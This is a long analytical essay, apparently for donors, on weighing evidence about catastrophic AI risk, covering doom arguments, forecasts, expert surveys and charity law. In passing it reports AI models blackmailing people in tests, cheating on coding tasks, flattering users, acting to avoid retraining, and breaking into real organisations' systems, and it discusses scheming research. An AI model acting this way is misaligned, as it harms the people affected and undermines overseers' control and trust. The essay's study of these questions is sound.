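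Doctors who compare a treatment to a parachute are often wrong. *The use and meaning of the parachute metaphor in biomedicine* found 21 articles that made such a comparison, and 14 of the treatments had been tested in randomised trials. The trials supported five of the claims, refuted seven and gave mixed results for two. The sample is small, and researchers may be more likely to test doubtful treatments than obvious ones. Even among the five that worked, the largest benefit was 44 percentage points, compared with nearly 100 for a parachute.

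Parachutes differ from the heart drugs partly in the risk of death without them. Almost everyone who falls from an aeroplane without a parachute dies, so wearing one can hardly make things worse. In CAST, 97% of the patients on placebo survived the trial, so the drugs could have saved at most three patients in 100 but could have killed many more.

Someone who thinks that AI will almost certainly kill everyone can therefore reasonably treat a promising safety measure as a parachute. But someone who puts the risk at 5% is more like the CAST doctors, because the world would probably be fine without the measure, and a harmful measure could do a lot of damage.

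How well researchers understand the mechanism also matters. *The use of mechanistic reasoning in assessing coronavirus interventions* sets demanding conditions, such as showing in several species that both strengthening and blocking a mechanism change the outcome. AI researchers can run experiments of this kind by adding and removing a penalty during training. But they can't run them on systems that don't exist yet, and applying their results to those systems is harder than applying results from animals to people.

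Some safety measures rely on short and simple mechanisms. A model without internet access can't easily attack a stranger's computer, though a very capable one might still find a way out. The UK AI Security Institute therefore hardly needed a trial before it stopped enabling internet access by default in its cyber tests. The case for changing a model's values through training depends on a much longer and less visible chain of causes.

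However, CAST doesn't show that mechanistic reasoning is worthless. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later made the opposite mistake by applying the trial's result to many kinds of heart disease that it hadn't studied.

### Are the arguments for doom unfalsifiable?

In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of stopping the development of superintelligence, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligent AI built with current training methods would have strange goals that nobody intended, and would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

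Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that this theory makes no testable predictions about earlier systems. They work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they are hostile reviewers.

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence for their claim that AI models have alien drives. They cite models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks and flattered users excessively. Barnett and colleagues answer that people do all of these things too. If a theory of human-like drives predicts this behaviour as well as a theory of alien drives does, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the examples don't favour either theory. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply by S.K., gives a better example for the alien side. One ChatGPT model developed a persona obsessed with spirals, which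 hardly anyone would expect from a person.

Barnett and colleagues also think it matters that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. S.K. replies that no current model could survive without people or take over the world, so an AI with dangerous goals would have no reason to attempt a takeover yet. If so, good behaviour today is weak evidence of safety.

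This defence is limited, because if bad behaviour would make a theory more likely, good behaviour must make it less likely, at least a little. Suppose a donor gives the theory a 10% chance and thinks a test is 50% likely to find bad behaviour. If finding it would raise the 10% to 15%, not finding it must lower the 10% to 5%, because the two equally likely results must average 10%. Yudkowsky and Soares can say that friendly chatbots are weak evidence against their theory, but they can't treat them as no evidence while counting every incident in its favour.

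In *Defend the integrity of physics*, Ellis and Silk (2014) suggest asking a theory's supporters what observation would persuade them to abandon it. Supporters of the broad claim that AI systems will sometimes pursue goals their developers didn't intend would have had a clear reason to abandon it if researchers had found that more and more capable models reliably did what people wanted. The narrower claim that a friendly-looking AI will turn on humanity once it is strong enough is much harder to test safely. A donor can accept the broad claim on the evidence and still doubt the narrower one.

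It is fair to ask the critics the same question. Barnett and colleagues argue that developers have made models much more controllable by finding and fixing problems. They thought the most plausible future risks were those with precedents, such as flattery and reward hacking. In 2026 AI agents broke into real organisations' systems, which is much more serious than flattery. But newer models have behaved better in tests, as the critics would expect. Both sides should say in advance what pattern of incidents would change their minds.

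In a theoretical argument, Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which shaped people to have children but produced people who use contraception. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing a person learns during life, while training directly adjusts every connection in a neural network, so its results should be more predictable. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the results will be predictable enough.

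Another common argument is that most possible goals would be disastrous for humanity, so an AI will probably end up with a disastrous one. In *Counting arguments and AI*, segyges argues that the same reasoning would seem to prove that autocorrect can't work, since most possible corrections are wrong. Training doesn't choose goals at random, so counting possible goals is uninformative unless someone also shows which ones training tends to produce.

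### The record of early predictions

When someone's arguments are hard to follow, readers can also check that person's past predictions. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, collected several of Yudkowsky's predictions that had failed or been overconfident, while Longterm Wiki's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* also lists some that succeeded. The table includes predictions by other people who worried about AI early.

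| Made | Prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Yudkowsky: nanotechnology will arrive by about 2010 and probably cause human extinction | Wrong |
| 2001 | Yudkowsky: his small team will probably build human-level AI by about 2010 | Wrong |
| 2008 | Yudkowsky: AI will become general, and one small project could suddenly leap far ahead | Right about generality; no such leap has happened |
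| 2008 | Steve Omohundro: AI systems with goals will tend to resist changes to those goals | Partly supported, by models that acted to avoid retraining |
| 2016 | Dario Amodei and colleagues: reward hacking will be a practical problem | Right |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy: at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 | Still open |
| 2021–22 | Yudkowsky: at least a 16% chance that AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | It happened |

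A correct prediction is stronger evidence when other people expected something else. The researcher Paul Christiano had put the chance of the olympiad result below 8%. The result therefore favours Yudkowsky's view of AI progress over Christiano's by a factor of about two, though neither had called it likely.

Lists like this are easy to bias, and Garfinkel describes his own examples as cherry-picked. Matthews (2026), by contrast, argues in *The AI people have been right a lot* that people who dismissed AI risk relied too much on precedent and the views of established institutions, which failed to foresee the past decade. Matthews works for Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder.

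Suppose one writer gets 10 of 40 bold predictions right and another gets 30 of 40 right. Someone could accurately list ten successes or ten failures for either writer, so a reader couldn't use such a list to decide which one to trust. The table has the same problem, because it includes only predictions that people still remember. A fairer test would take every prediction from documents chosen before anyone checked the results. It would also include forgotten writers, since people often become well known because a bold prediction came true.

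Most of the clear successes concern what AI would be able to do. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, a former sceptic, writes in *On being wrong about AI* that progress in AI has been almost entirely empirical, and that he changed his mind when he saw it. He then spent two years at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety. Waiting for that evidence was a reasonable way to avoid false alarms, but a donor who waited as long would have missed the chance to fund the field in its early years.

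These successes are weaker evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Many people who expected rapid progress, including some who build AI, never accepted the arguments that it could cause extinction. For example, early writers might have been 60% likely to be right about AI's progress if their fears were justified, and 40% likely if they weren't. The likelihood ratio would then be 1.5, and their record on progress would raise a reader's confidence that the danger is real from 5% to about 7%, as much as one persuasive essay would.

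## How much weight can expert opinion, forecasts and endorsements bear?

A donor who can't assess the arguments about AI may have to rely on people who can. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that other leading researchers soon supported the warning. One of them, Paul Christiano, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

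Hubinger works with models that outsiders never see, so his opinion should count for more than a stranger's. But people who fear AI are more likely to take jobs in alignment, so Anthropic might well have a worried head of alignment even if the danger were small. As with a persuasive essay, a donor has to ask how likely they would be to hear this opinion if it were wrong.

### Surveys of AI researchers

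Surveys can reach researchers who don't work on safety. The research group AI Impacts ran the most widely quoted one in 2023, with 2,778 respondents. One question was how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that, depending on the question, 37.8% to 51.4% of the respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

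Only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts invited took part in its survey. If a fifth of researchers were seriously worried and were twice as likely to reply as the rest, a third of the replies would come from worried people. Self-selection can have a much larger effect. The audience at a public Harvard event on the subject answered a similar question beforehand, and their average answer was 50.5%.

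The wording of the question also matters. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Existential risk was not their main concern. The two surveys are compatible, since a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about harms that seem more likely or more immediate. But a donor who had read only one survey would have a very different impression of the field from a donor who had read only the other.

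Some surveys get high figures because they define catastrophe broadly. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk and gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A million deaths counted as a catastrophe, but so did a financial loss of more than $100 billion or very large intangible harms.

More than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI, as Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. This is fairly strong evidence that concern has spread beyond a small group of campaigners. It is weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, because researchers may want slower progress for other reasons, such as the effect on jobs.

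### Forecasts of catastrophe

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the best recent figures. In May and June 2026, a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and *superforecasters* (people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests) estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The table shows the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

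| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes the difference between the scenarios as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the difference for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Much of the disagreement about catastrophe may therefore be disagreement about how fast AI will improve, which people can check within a few years. However, the scenarios are contentious, and when the panel began, *A major flaw* (2025) criticized even the panel's slowest scenario as extremely aggressive.

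Medians also hide how much the experts disagree. Across all questions in the panel's early surveys, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had earlier measured this disagreement for extinction itself. After 169 experts and superforecasters spent months trying to change each other's minds, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for long discussions. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group's median afterwards was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, on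 a question that also covered some catastrophes short of extinction. If the groups were still this far apart after sharing evidence, they probably disagreed about something more basic.

The disagreement matters less to a donor than it seems. To match bed nets, the Resolution grant would have to remove 1/760 of the total risk if the superforecasters' figure is right, or 1/6,000 if the AI experts' figure is right. Neither group estimated how much of the risk a grant can remove, so their forecasts don't show whether either reduction is achievable, though both may sound achievable.

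### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of the probability of existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they ask how a forecaster could convince a sceptic that such an estimate is right.

Past cases are little help in forecasting extinction by AI, because it has no base rate. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of other animals and the Industrial Revolution as *reference classes* (sets of comparable events), but neither provides much evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

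A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as it does when physicists use thousands of smaller impacts to estimate how often giant asteroids strike. AI has no such agreed theory. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the tournament's written rationales, they found mostly speculation that anyone might engage in.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to relying on a forecaster's track record, because someone who predicts elections well may know nothing about extinction, and because scores are a poor way to tell whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better.

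This number is so large because the experiment compares total scores, and nearly all the events in it have probabilities above 1%. Looking only at the low forecasts is much quicker. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, the forecasts are probably too high, because if 1% were right, the chance of this would be only about 5%. So people can catch a forecaster who exaggerates ordinary rare events, but they still can't tell whether the same person exaggerates the risk of extinction, and the objection about reference classes stands.

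The tournament's first results support that objection. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on those 38 questions and their beliefs about long-term risks. A donor therefore can't settle the dispute by trusting whoever has forecast best so far.

Other results count against the critics. The superforecasters were no more accurate overall than the experts, and they were worse on AI, although Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if anyone's estimates deserve trust, it is the superforecasters'. On average, the superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI made on four benchmarks, while the experts had given it 24.6%. The experts also did far better on the tournament's short-term questions than the educated public, whose typical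 member scored about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor and says that experts guess no better than anyone else. These results suggest that expertise helps with questions about the next few years, but nobody knows whether it helps with extinction.

Critics of the essay made two other good points. Aryeh Englander, commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI Snake Oil, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how the two can be confident that restricting AI would be unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus argues in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that numbers make people accountable, because others can check who was right about AI progress. Nobody can check this if people say only that the danger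 is "serious".

Narayanan and Kapoor later argued that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity, whose effects will take decades to spread, and that governments should focus on making society resilient. This is also a forecast, mainly about how quickly people will adopt AI, so fast progress on benchmarks doesn't refute it.

Their argument is aimed at governments that use forecasts to restrict people's freedom without a justification that reasonable people could accept. They accept that forecasts may help private decision-makers, and a donor who funds alignment research restricts nobody. But funding a campaign to restrict AI is closer to the case they have in mind, and a donor who does so should have a better argument than an expert's forecast.

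### Ten endorsers or one?

Suppose a donor gives a claim a 1% chance of being true. Ten experts then endorse it, and each endorsement is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the experts reached their views independently, their endorsements multiply the donor's odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The odds rise from 1:99 to 1,024:99, a probability of about 91%. If all ten are repeating what they read in one essay, the donor has only one piece of evidence, and the probability rises to about 2%.

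| Independent sources behind the ten endorsements | A 1% belief becomes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 5 | 24% |
| 10 | 91% |

Most real cases fall between independent judgment and copied opinion. The researchers who spoke up in September 2026 had thought about AI risk for years and didn't get their opinions from Hubinger. But many people in the field say Eliezer Yudkowsky's early writings drew them into it, and they read the same forums and know each other. It also adds little that the researchers spoke within days of each other, since the timing mostly shows when they decided to speak.

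Expert estimates also differ. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) compares Hubinger's estimate with two others. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the chance of extinction at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, who now runs Resolution, put it at about 50% but didn't name a period. All these estimates imply a large danger, but they can't all come from the same well-supported model of how AI will develop. Irving's estimate is also a poor reason to support the Resolution grant, because a funder that looks for people who take the danger seriously will find grantees with high estimates.

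Evidence from events can overlap in the same way. On each of the four AI benchmarks in the tournament, the experts had given the actual result two to four times the probability that superforecasters had. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, but models improved on all four tests for much the same reasons, so the combined support for the experts' view of AI is probably closer to the ratio for a single test.

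Shared mistakes also limit what a donor can gain by averaging opinions. Taking the median of the tournament's forecasts made them considerably more accurate, because individual errors partly cancelled out. But taking the median could not correct the forecasts of AI progress, because most people had erred in the same direction.

### Who gains from the warning?

An AI company that calls its next model dangerously powerful is also telling investors and customers that the model is capable. Suppose it would say this 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1, so the statement should barely change a donor's estimate of the danger. Employees who ask for limits on their own employer provide stronger evidence, because they risk their careers and perhaps the value of their shares. If 10% of them would do this when the danger was real and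 2% when it wasn't, the ratio would be 5.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter warning of "a real risk" that once AI systems did much of the AI research themselves, their capabilities would outrun people's ability to understand or control them. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that research.

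Signing this letter was less risky than it looks, because the signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. An employee whose boss has signed risks very little by signing too. The letter also asks only for the means to slow down, not for anyone to slow down yet. The number of signatures isn't very informative either, since these companies employ many more people and nobody knows how many refused to sign and how many never saw the letter.

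Critics call such appeals *regulatory capture*, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. A slowdown that applied to everyone could protect the leading companies. When chief executives called for one in September, China dismissed it as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Loi and colleagues add that talk of extinction costs a company nothing, because its profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't.

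Capture explains the signatures of the chief executives, who have a lead to protect, better than it explains the signature of someone like Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who added a comment to the letter calling the competition between companies a "deadly race". If a company has a selfish motive, its warning is weak evidence, but the danger may still be real, because a company can profit from saying something true.

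A company's admissions of present faults are more informative than predictions of doom. Anthropic gained little by disclosing that its models had broken into other organisations' systems, and the disclosure could have brought lawsuits or new rules. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a former OpenAI researcher says that claims about how good AI will be face a "much, much lower bar" inside the company than claims about its downsides. If so, the bad news that OpenAI does publish deserves extra weight, and the absence of bad news is very little reassurance.

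### A field that reviews itself

Much AI safety research appears on company websites or on forums such as LessWrong, without review by outside academics. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers why they avoided the usual conferences and journals. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy.

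Academics who study language models complain that newcomers from the safety field keep rediscovering existing methods. A group of researchers compared work on AI "scheming" (secretly pursuing goals that developers didn't intend) with the ape language studies of 50 years ago, in which scientists who hoped to find language in apes read too much into the animals' behavior. They noted that a small, close-knit set of authors had written most of the scheming papers. Reviewers within such a set are friendly to the work, so their approval adds little evidence.

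Defenders answer that journals are too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, by which time the models have changed. Peer review in computer science is also often poor. Some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT review papers for them, a practice that a major conference has condemned. AI researchers outside the safety field also mostly read each other's papers before peer review.

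These are good reasons to publish before review, but they don't explain why a field with hundreds of millions of dollars should go without hostile reviewers. Review doesn't have to take place in a journal. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what share of panellists would eventually choose each scenario for AI progress, but its launch report confused this with how likely each scenario is. Critics on an effective altruism forum noticed the error and the institute corrected it, as recorded in the discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The forum is one of the field's own, but the critics were sceptical of the report and had no reason to protect it.

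Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, which also funds much of the field. This makes Transformer's criticism more credible, since a publication that relies on that funder has more reason to keep quiet.

### Ranking the signals

The table ranks the signals by how well they separate true claims from false ones, starting with the best. The order is a judgement, and a careful survey can easily be better evidence than a careless forecast.

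| Signal | What it is evidence of | Would it differ if that were false? |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on past forecasts about AI | Who understands AI progress | Yes, other people would have scored better |
| Warnings that cost the speaker something | Informed people are sincerely worried | Usually |
| Agreement between people with separate evidence | The danger is real | Often, if the evidence really is separate |
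| A broad survey of researchers | What the field believes | Yes, but the field could be wrong |
| One expert's probability of extinction | What that expert believes | Yes, but it depends heavily on outlook |
| Prestige | The danger is real | Not much |
| Popularity | The danger is real | Not much |
| A company's warning about its own product | The product is dangerous | Hardly |
| The donor's own conviction | The danger is real | No |

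Prestige ranks low because prestigious people disagree so much that a donor who decides to trust them still has to choose which ones. Shendruk lists estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity from some of the best-known people in the field. Sam Altman of OpenAI says only that it is above zero, Amodei says 10–25%, and Yudkowsky says over 95%.

Popular opinion is at least more consistent. In five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down (Hendrix 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). But this doesn't seem to be because they think the danger is high. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI disaster that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the public gave it a 35% chance, compared with 62% from the experts and 70% from the superforecasters.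 Popularity is more useful to a donor considering a campaign for new laws, since it suggests the campaign might succeed.

A donor's own conviction comes last because it is the donor's prior, not new evidence. Anyone who also treats the strength of that belief as a reason for it counts it twice.

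## How does the law tell reasoned advocacy from unsupported opinion?

Charities get tax breaks, so courts and tax authorities have to decide which groups qualify, usually without deciding whether a group's cause is right. English courts ask for evidence that a charity's purpose benefits the public, while the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) looks at how an advocacy group presents its case.

### Belief and proof

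In 1946 Evelyn Coats put money in trust for a Carmelite priory in Notting Hill, London, on condition that the priory's purposes were charitable in law. The nuns lived in seclusion and, according to The Spectator's *The appeal heard and dismissed by the House of Lords*, kept strict silence and did not teach, nurse or visit the poor. The argument for the priory was that their prayers helped the world at large and that their way of life inspired people outside.

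In *Gilmour v Coats* (1949), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously rejected the claim that nuns' prayers made a gift to their convent charitable. Lord Simonds did not deny that God might answer the prayers, but he said that the benefit was "manifestly not susceptible of proof". A donor's belief in the benefit could not make a gift charitable, whatever the cause.

Nobody can prove that AI safety work has prevented a catastrophe, but most safety research produces findings that outsiders can check, which the nuns' contemplation did not. English courts have generally treated societies for scientific research as charitable. An AI safety group that published nothing and relied on its members' conviction that they were lowering the risk would be much more like the priory.

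English law also distinguishes proving a benefit from measuring it. *Public benefit* (2013), guidance from the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, says a charity must be able to identify how its purpose is beneficial and support this with evidence where necessary. Personal opinion isn't enough, but the charity doesn't have to quantify the benefit. The Commission gives the example of looking at works of art, which can improve a person's taste even though the improvement is hard to measure. It needs no evidence that emergency aid after a natural disaster is beneficial, but it may ask for evidence that a therapy heals people. An AI safety charity therefore wouldn't need an efficacy metric, though it might well have to show that its purpose was beneficial.

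It is less clear how an AI safety charity could show that its work benefits the public. Since the Charities Act 2006, nobody may presume that a purpose does so just because it is, for example, religious or educational. In *Gilmour v Coats Revisited* (2016), the charity lawyer Robert Meakin expects that all charities will therefore have difficulty proving intangible benefits. In the past, courts wanted evidence that "enlightened opinion" accepted such a benefit. That test might help AI safety a little, since many leading researchers take the danger seriously, but they agree much less about which work reduces it.

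Meakin also doubts that *Gilmour v Coats* is still a reliable guide to the law on private worship. A reader replied that no court in the cases he cites treated purely private worship as charitable, which seems a fair objection.

### Campaigns to change the law

Some AI safety money pays for attempts to change the law, which English courts do not accept as a charitable purpose. In a 1917 case about a legacy to the Secular Society, which wanted to disestablish the Church among other things, Lord Parker explained why. Anyone may campaign for a new law, but a court cannot tell whether the change would be good for the public, so it cannot call a gift for that purpose charitable. (The society got its legacy anyway. It was a company, and could accept a gift as an ordinary person could.)

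Lord Parker's reason was the court's ignorance, and he did not disapprove of campaigning. Luke Muehlhauser was similarly unsure about tighter AI regulation.

The House of Lords went further in *National Anti-Vivisection Society v Commissioners of Inland Revenue* (1947). The society wanted to ban all experiments on living animals, which meant replacing an Act of 1876. It claimed a tax exemption as a charity, relying on an 1895 judgment that anti-vivisection societies were charitable. The tax commissioners heard a great deal of evidence and concluded that animal experiments had led to many valuable cures. They had no direct evidence that a ban would improve public morals, and they thought that even if it did, the harm to medicine would far outweigh the benefit. They allowed the claim only because they felt bound by the 1895 judgment. Higher courts reversed their decision, and the House of Lords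 dismissed the society's appeal.

The society lost both because its main aim was political and because success would do more harm than good. These reasons are hard to reconcile, since a court that cannot judge whether a new law would be good had apparently judged that this one would be bad. Perhaps it could do so because the evidence of harm was unusually strong. Few proposals for regulating AI have such strong evidence for or against them.

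Courts and the Charity Commission still weigh harm against benefit. Critics who say that safety research speeds up AI would need evidence that a particular charity's purpose was likely to have this effect, and the harm would have to outweigh the benefit. The Charity Commission says that a registered charity's trustees must also identify and minimise the risk of harm, and report each year on how they have benefited the public.

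A purpose can also stop being charitable as the evidence changes. In the vivisection case, Lord Simonds imagined a gift to help the poor in one specified way. If evidence showed that this kind of help injured the community, he would not call the gift charitable, even if a court three hundred years earlier might have. The Charity Commission quotes this example in its analysis of the law.

### From "full and fair" to the methodology test

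An American group that qualifies as *educational* can receive tax-deductible donations, which many groups need to survive. A 1959 Treasury regulation lets a group argue for one side and still be educational if it gives a "sufficiently full and fair exposition of the pertinent facts" for people to reach their own conclusions. A group whose main function is to present unsupported opinion does not qualify.

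This was more generous than the earlier rules. From 1919, the Treasury had excluded groups formed to spread "controversial or partisan propaganda". According to Reed's *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2013), the IRS at first turned down mainstream and unpopular groups about equally often, but by the end of the 1920s it was more likely to turn down those with minority views.

The new rule had a similar problem. In 1974 Big Mama Rag, a feminist newspaper in Colorado, applied for educational status, and the IRS refused. A trial court agreed with the IRS because it found the paper too "doctrinaire". In *Big Mama Rag, Inc. v. United States* (1980), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision and held that the regulation was too vague to be constitutional.

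The court could not tell which groups had to meet the standard. An IRS handbook equated taking a position with being controversial, which left officials to decide what was controversial. The court also could not tell what "full and fair" meant or who was supposed to judge it. Vague rules make it easy for officials to act on their own opinions, and there were signs that IRS officials had done so. They had told the paper's lawyer that the paper could qualify only if it agreed not to advocate the view that homosexuality was normal.

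The government proposed separating appeals to the mind from appeals to the emotions. In response, the court compared two bumper stickers, one saying that smoking is hazardous to your health and the other showing a skull and crossbones with the words "Smoking rots your lungs". The second is more emotional, but both give the same message with the same amount of factual detail, so the court considered them equally educational. The court also gave little weight to facts and statistics in themselves, because people can easily distort them. It agreed with the trial court that a group does not have to present views it opposes.

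Three years later, in *National Alliance v. United States* (1983), the same court considered a white supremacist group's newsletter. It reported violent crimes by black people, named Jews in important positions, and called for the violent removal of both groups from society. The court ruled that no reasonable definition of "educational" could include this.

The court mainly faulted the newsletter's reasoning. Even if every reported crime had happened, a few crimes could not support sweeping claims about whole races, and the newsletter hardly tried to connect the two. The court added that as a claim becomes harder to demonstrate, education requires more than "mere assertion and repetition". By this standard, a group that says superintelligent AI will escape human control must explain its reasoning more fully than one that says current models sometimes cheat.

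During the case, the IRS presented a *methodology test* for deciding whether advocacy is educational. The court thought the test reduced the vagueness but did not decide whether it reduced it enough. The IRS published a version in the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 86-43* (1986), or Revenue Procedure 86-43. It says that officials should judge the method a group uses to present its views, whether or not they agree with the views, and that unpopular opinions can qualify. It gives four warning signs:

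- A significant part of what the group says has no facts to support it.
- The group distorts the facts that it does give.
- It makes heavy use of inflammatory and insulting language, and bases its conclusions more on strong feelings than on objective judgement.
- It ignores how much its audience already knows, and so does little to help people understand the subject.

Any one of these counts against a group, although the IRS allows exceptions. A group that passes must still obey the limits on lobbying and stay out of election campaigns.

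Earlier rulings under the "full and fair" rule show what the IRS looks for. The Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(3) Organizations* (2012) describes a group promoting tolerance of homosexuality that qualified in 1978 because its materials fully documented the facts behind its conclusions. Another group, which warned Americans about an extreme political doctrine, had plenty of data on the doctrine's activities. It did not qualify because it also accused people of disloyalty by innuendo, for instance by listing organisations they belonged to without saying how they were involved.

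### Is the test fair?

In 1994 the US Tax Court ruled that the methodology test was clear enough to be constitutional. The group that challenged it was an easy case, because its newsletter's standards for Supreme Court justices included "No odd or foreign name" and "No beard". The test is much harder to apply to a serious group with an unpopular opinion.

Lu, in *Flunking the Methodology Test* (2004), objects that the IRS applies the methodology test only to groups that officials regard as advocates, and that the rules still don't say which groups count as advocates. Popular opinions may also seem to need less support, because readers already accept the assumptions behind them. Most Americans now tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast or should slow down, so an official might accept that claim from an AI safety group without evidence but demand a lot of evidence for the claim that AI should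 move faster.

Lu would abandon the scheme and refuse educational status only to groups whose activities break the law or violate fundamental public policy. That would give officials less discretion, but they would lose a way to refuse a subsidy to groups that offer the public only slogans.

Reed suspects that the IRS also applies an unpublished fifth criterion, whether a group presents opposing views. This could require a group to publicise the opinions it exists to oppose, which Reed considers a violation of free speech. He found only two documented cases, from 1999 and 2004, and in the 2004 case the IRS had other grounds for refusing. There could be more cases, because the IRS rarely publishes its reasons.

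He also notes that some hate groups have obtained charitable status, which suggests that the IRS is often lenient in practice.

The case most relevant to a philanthropic funder is the Ninth Circuit's *Parks Foundation v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2017). A private foundation had paid for nine radio advertisements. The court agreed that the advertisements distorted or left out facts, and that many used inflammatory language, so the spending was not educational. The foundation owed tax on the spending, and its manager also owed tax personally because he had approved it.

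Judge Bybee agreed with the result but questioned whether the test suited the case. The IRS had designed it to assess everything a group publishes, but the court was applying it to individual items of spending. The difference could matter a great deal for a campaign about AI. A short radio advertisement has little room for evidence, so it might fail if judged alone, even if the group behind it has published hundreds of careful pages. The skull-and-crossbones sticker might fail for the same reason.

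### Two passages about AI risk

Here are two invented passages from leaflets for the general public. Both use the UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5 to argue for stricter control of AI.

> In 2026 a British government institute tested an AI model on a simulated computer network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. It had internet access and lacked some of the usual safeguards, so this probably happens less often in ordinary use. But a more capable model could do more damage in the same way, and companies are under pressure to release new models quickly. We think governments should require independent tests before each release.

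> AI attacks innocent people one time in five. The greedy psychopaths who build it know that it will kill your children, and they don't care. Only an idiot or a paid liar could still oppose a ban.

The first passage should pass the published test. It gives a fact, mentions an important limitation, and explains how the fact leads to the proposal, in words a newcomer can follow. A reader who disagrees can see where to object, perhaps by arguing that companies' own tests are good enough. The passage doesn't present the other side. The test doesn't require that, although Reed's two cases suggest it might help.

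The second passage shows all four warning signs. "One time in five" is roughly the right fraction, but without the conditions of the test it becomes a false claim about AI in general. The passage offers no evidence for its claim about what the developers know, or for its prediction that AI will kill anyone. It relies on insults, and someone new to the subject would learn nothing from it about how an AI system could hurt people.

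The verdicts would be the same if the passages opposed regulation. A leaflet that called worried researchers a doomsday cult and offered one polite chatbot as proof that AI is safe would fail for the same reasons. The IRS would look at the rest of a group's publications, so the group wouldn't necessarily lose its tax-exempt status over one bad leaflet.

### What passing is worth

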